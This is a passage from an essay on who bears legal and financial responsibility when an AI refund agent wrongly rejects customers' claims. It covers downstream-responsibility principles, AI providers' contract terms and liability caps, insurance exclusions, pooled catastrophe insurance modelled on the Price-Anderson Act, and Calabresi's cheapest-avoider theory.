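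On this view, the translation firm is responsible for accepting the scanned date without checking its format, and the integrator is responsible for letting its agent accept the translation. The trainer is responsible for how its model responds to a prompt, but not for what the agent then does with the response. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user is responsible for choosing to use the chain.

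The principle lets an investigator start at the refusal and work backwards without first finding the whole chain. At each hand-off, she asks whether the recipient should have accepted what it was given. The principle also gives every firm a reason to check what it receives.

But someone can be free to reject an output without being able to tell that it is wrong. The shop's clerk could overturn any refusal, but had only 72 seconds to judge it. The owner of Matthias's exploding candle had accepted it too, yet the manufacturer was responsible. Burgess partly allows for this, since he leaves providers responsible for serious bugs and thinks negligence by anyone in the chain could shift the blame. A court would still face the original difficulty of deciding what was negligent.

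The principle is weakest when the injured party never agreed to take part. Burgess holds that a tool is responsible for allowing the access an agent asks for. Applied literally to the July breach, this would make Hugging Face partly responsible for letting OpenAI's agents in. He avoids that result by adding a rule that the agent is responsible for any harm to third parties, so in such cases the added rule, more than the principle, determines who is responsible.

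### What contracts change

Trainers' standard contracts resemble the downstream principle. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate and suitable, though the version quoted here is undated, mentions older products and may no longer apply. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs before using them, with human review where appropriate. The customer is whoever buys access to the model, which in the refund case is the integrator.

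Both contracts include indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's liability. Each trainer promises to defend customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property rights, but neither makes a similar promise about wrong decisions. OpenAI's terms also require the customer to cover third-party claims related to any application it builds, which would include the refund agent. Anthropic's requirement is narrower, applying only to claims related to the customer's inputs or to uses that break certain rules. However, "inputs" could cover a lot, since everything the agent sends to the model is an input.

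Both trainers also cap their liability to the customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to the indemnities or, in OpenAI's case, to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If the integrator at the invented shop has no other clients and pays the trainer $600 a month, the cap is $7,200, about a fifth of the trainer's Shapley share of $34,700. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, Meta's commercial terms have a similar cap of $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater.

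Meta tried to go further in October 2026. Under its proposed terms, businesses would be "solely responsible" for its AI features and their output, and would assume all the risks, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, compares this clause with earlier wording that applied to advertisers who chose to use Meta's AI tools. The new clause would also have covered features that Meta switched on itself, even though a business can hardly be the party best placed to control a feature it never chose. Advertising agencies were already complaining that Meta's tools had altered live ads without anyone asking.

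Meta postponed the terms to November 20 and then suspended them indefinitely, as Tameez reported in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (2026) on November 5. On November 9, Dickinson Wright criticized an unnamed provider for making customers "solely responsible". That provider appears to be Meta, in which case the clause wasn't in force.

Integrators in turn pass the risk on to their customers. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* reports that suppliers of AI agents in Britain usually promise reasonable care or good industry practice but refuse to guarantee accuracy. It gives the example of a customer-service agent that pays refunds. An integrator can keep such a promise by testing the agent properly before launch, even if the agent later refuses thousands of valid claims. A shop with more bargaining power could ask for a different promise, such as a wrongful refusal rate below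 1.5%, but the shop would then have to measure that rate.

#### Why these terms don't bind the injured

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. The kettle customer never accepted the trainer's terms, so those terms can't take away any claim she has against the trainer. If she won, the trainer would have to pay her in full and could then try to recover the money from the integrator under an indemnity in their contract. For product liability, the revised EU directive explicitly prevents a company from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

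The firm that gives an indemnity must also be able to pay. If a trainer's only protection is an indemnity from a start-up that has gone bankrupt, the trainer bears the loss. WhatsApp addresses a similar risk in its terms for companies that connect other businesses to its messaging service. If such a company hasn't made sure that a client accepted WhatsApp's terms, it becomes "jointly and severally liable" for what the client does, so WhatsApp can pursue it as well as the client.

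Courts may also refuse to enforce a clause that limits liability between the firms themselves. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, doesn't let a company limit its liability for harm it causes wilfully. In Britain, a clause in standard terms that limits liability for negligence generally has to be reasonable. A judge might well ask whether it is reasonable for a trainer to leave a small integrator with the cost of a flaw that only the trainer could have found.

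### Insurance and its exclusions

A business that can't pass on a risk by contract can try to insure it, but insurers are wary of AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to stop general liability policies from covering claims that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that removes almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professional firms. A shop's ordinary policy may therefore not cover its agent, and the shop has reason to reread it at each renewal. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property anyway, so they would be of little use against the purely financial losses in the refund case.

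In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by a start-up called Armilla, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than they did when the insurer first assessed them. This cover would suit the refund agent, but it requires the fixed baseline that the invented shop lacked.

AI is hard to insure partly because many systems could fail together. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of losing $128,000. If the failures are independent, an insurer expects about ten claims a year, will rarely see more than 20, and can charge each shop a little over $1,280. If all the shops use the same model with the same kind of memory, they may all fail in the same year. The insurer's average annual cost would be the same, but it would owe nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $128 million in the other.

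Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants in a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026 raised this problem of shared weaknesses while discussing whether to make insurance against catastrophic AI risks compulsory, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law requires the operator of an American nuclear power plant to buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

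The scheme avoids much of the dispute over who was at fault. The operator's insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims' compensation comes from the same fund whichever company made the mistake. The scheme also gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up an institute that inspects their plants.

Such a scheme would be harder to run for AI. Nuclear insurers have decades of experience with a technology that changes slowly, whereas AI, as the panel noted, changes so quickly that any price would be a guess. There are also far fewer companies to share the cost. If six AI developers had to provide a common fund of $15 billion, each would owe up to $2.5 billion for an accident at a rival. The scheme would suit catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, but it would do nothing for people with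 small losses, like the kettle customer. A cap also means that the companies don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents, which are the most important ones to discourage.

### Placing the loss on the cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a good reason to take precautions, and courts spend less time weighing each party's fault.

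In the invented shop example, this is probably the integrator. Suppose it could have made the memory keep lessons from slow cases as well as quick ones for $3,000, and that due care required nothing more of it. On the assumed figures, this change would have cut the loss from $128,000 to $32,000 and also helped every other shop that bought the agent. The shop could have achieved the same reduction by rechecking a sample of refusals, but that would have cost $12,000 a year and protected only its own customers. The trainer's test would have cost $200,000.

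The argument works best when one precaution makes the others unnecessary, which isn't the case here. If only the integrator takes care, the precaution and the remaining loss cost $3,000 + $32,000 = $35,000. If the shop also takes care, the total falls to $3,000 + $12,000 + $8,000 = $23,000. But a shop that knows the integrator will pay for everything has no financial reason to spend the $12,000. A regulator could restore that reason by charging each party what its own care would have saved, but it would then collect $264,000 for the original loss, more than twice the harm. Negligence rules can do better, because if the law requires reasonable care from both firms, each has a reason to take it even when it expects the other to.

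The party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost may be too poor for liability to influence it. An integrator with $20,000 in assets can't lose more than that, whether its agent causes $50,000 of damage or $5 million. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it and charged careless firms more.

Sometimes the cheapest avoider is the injured person. If the kettle customer's receipt was slightly blurred, she could easily have sent a sharper photograph, and applying the idea strictly would leave her with the loss. That seems wrong, because the receipt was good enough to prove her claim and the shop owed her the refund. The idea is more persuasive among firms that chose to do business with each other and can adjust their prices to the risk. But the standard terms between such firms don't follow it, because they leave the integrator with the cost of a bad output even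 when the cause lies in training, which only the trainer can change.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by making the firm that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost pay first, and the other careless firms pay whatever it can't. This would protect customers if the integrator went bankrupt, and give the shop some reason to check that the integrator selling it an agent was solvent and insured. The trainer would face the same risk from thousands of integrators it has never met, and would presumably raise its prices to cover it.
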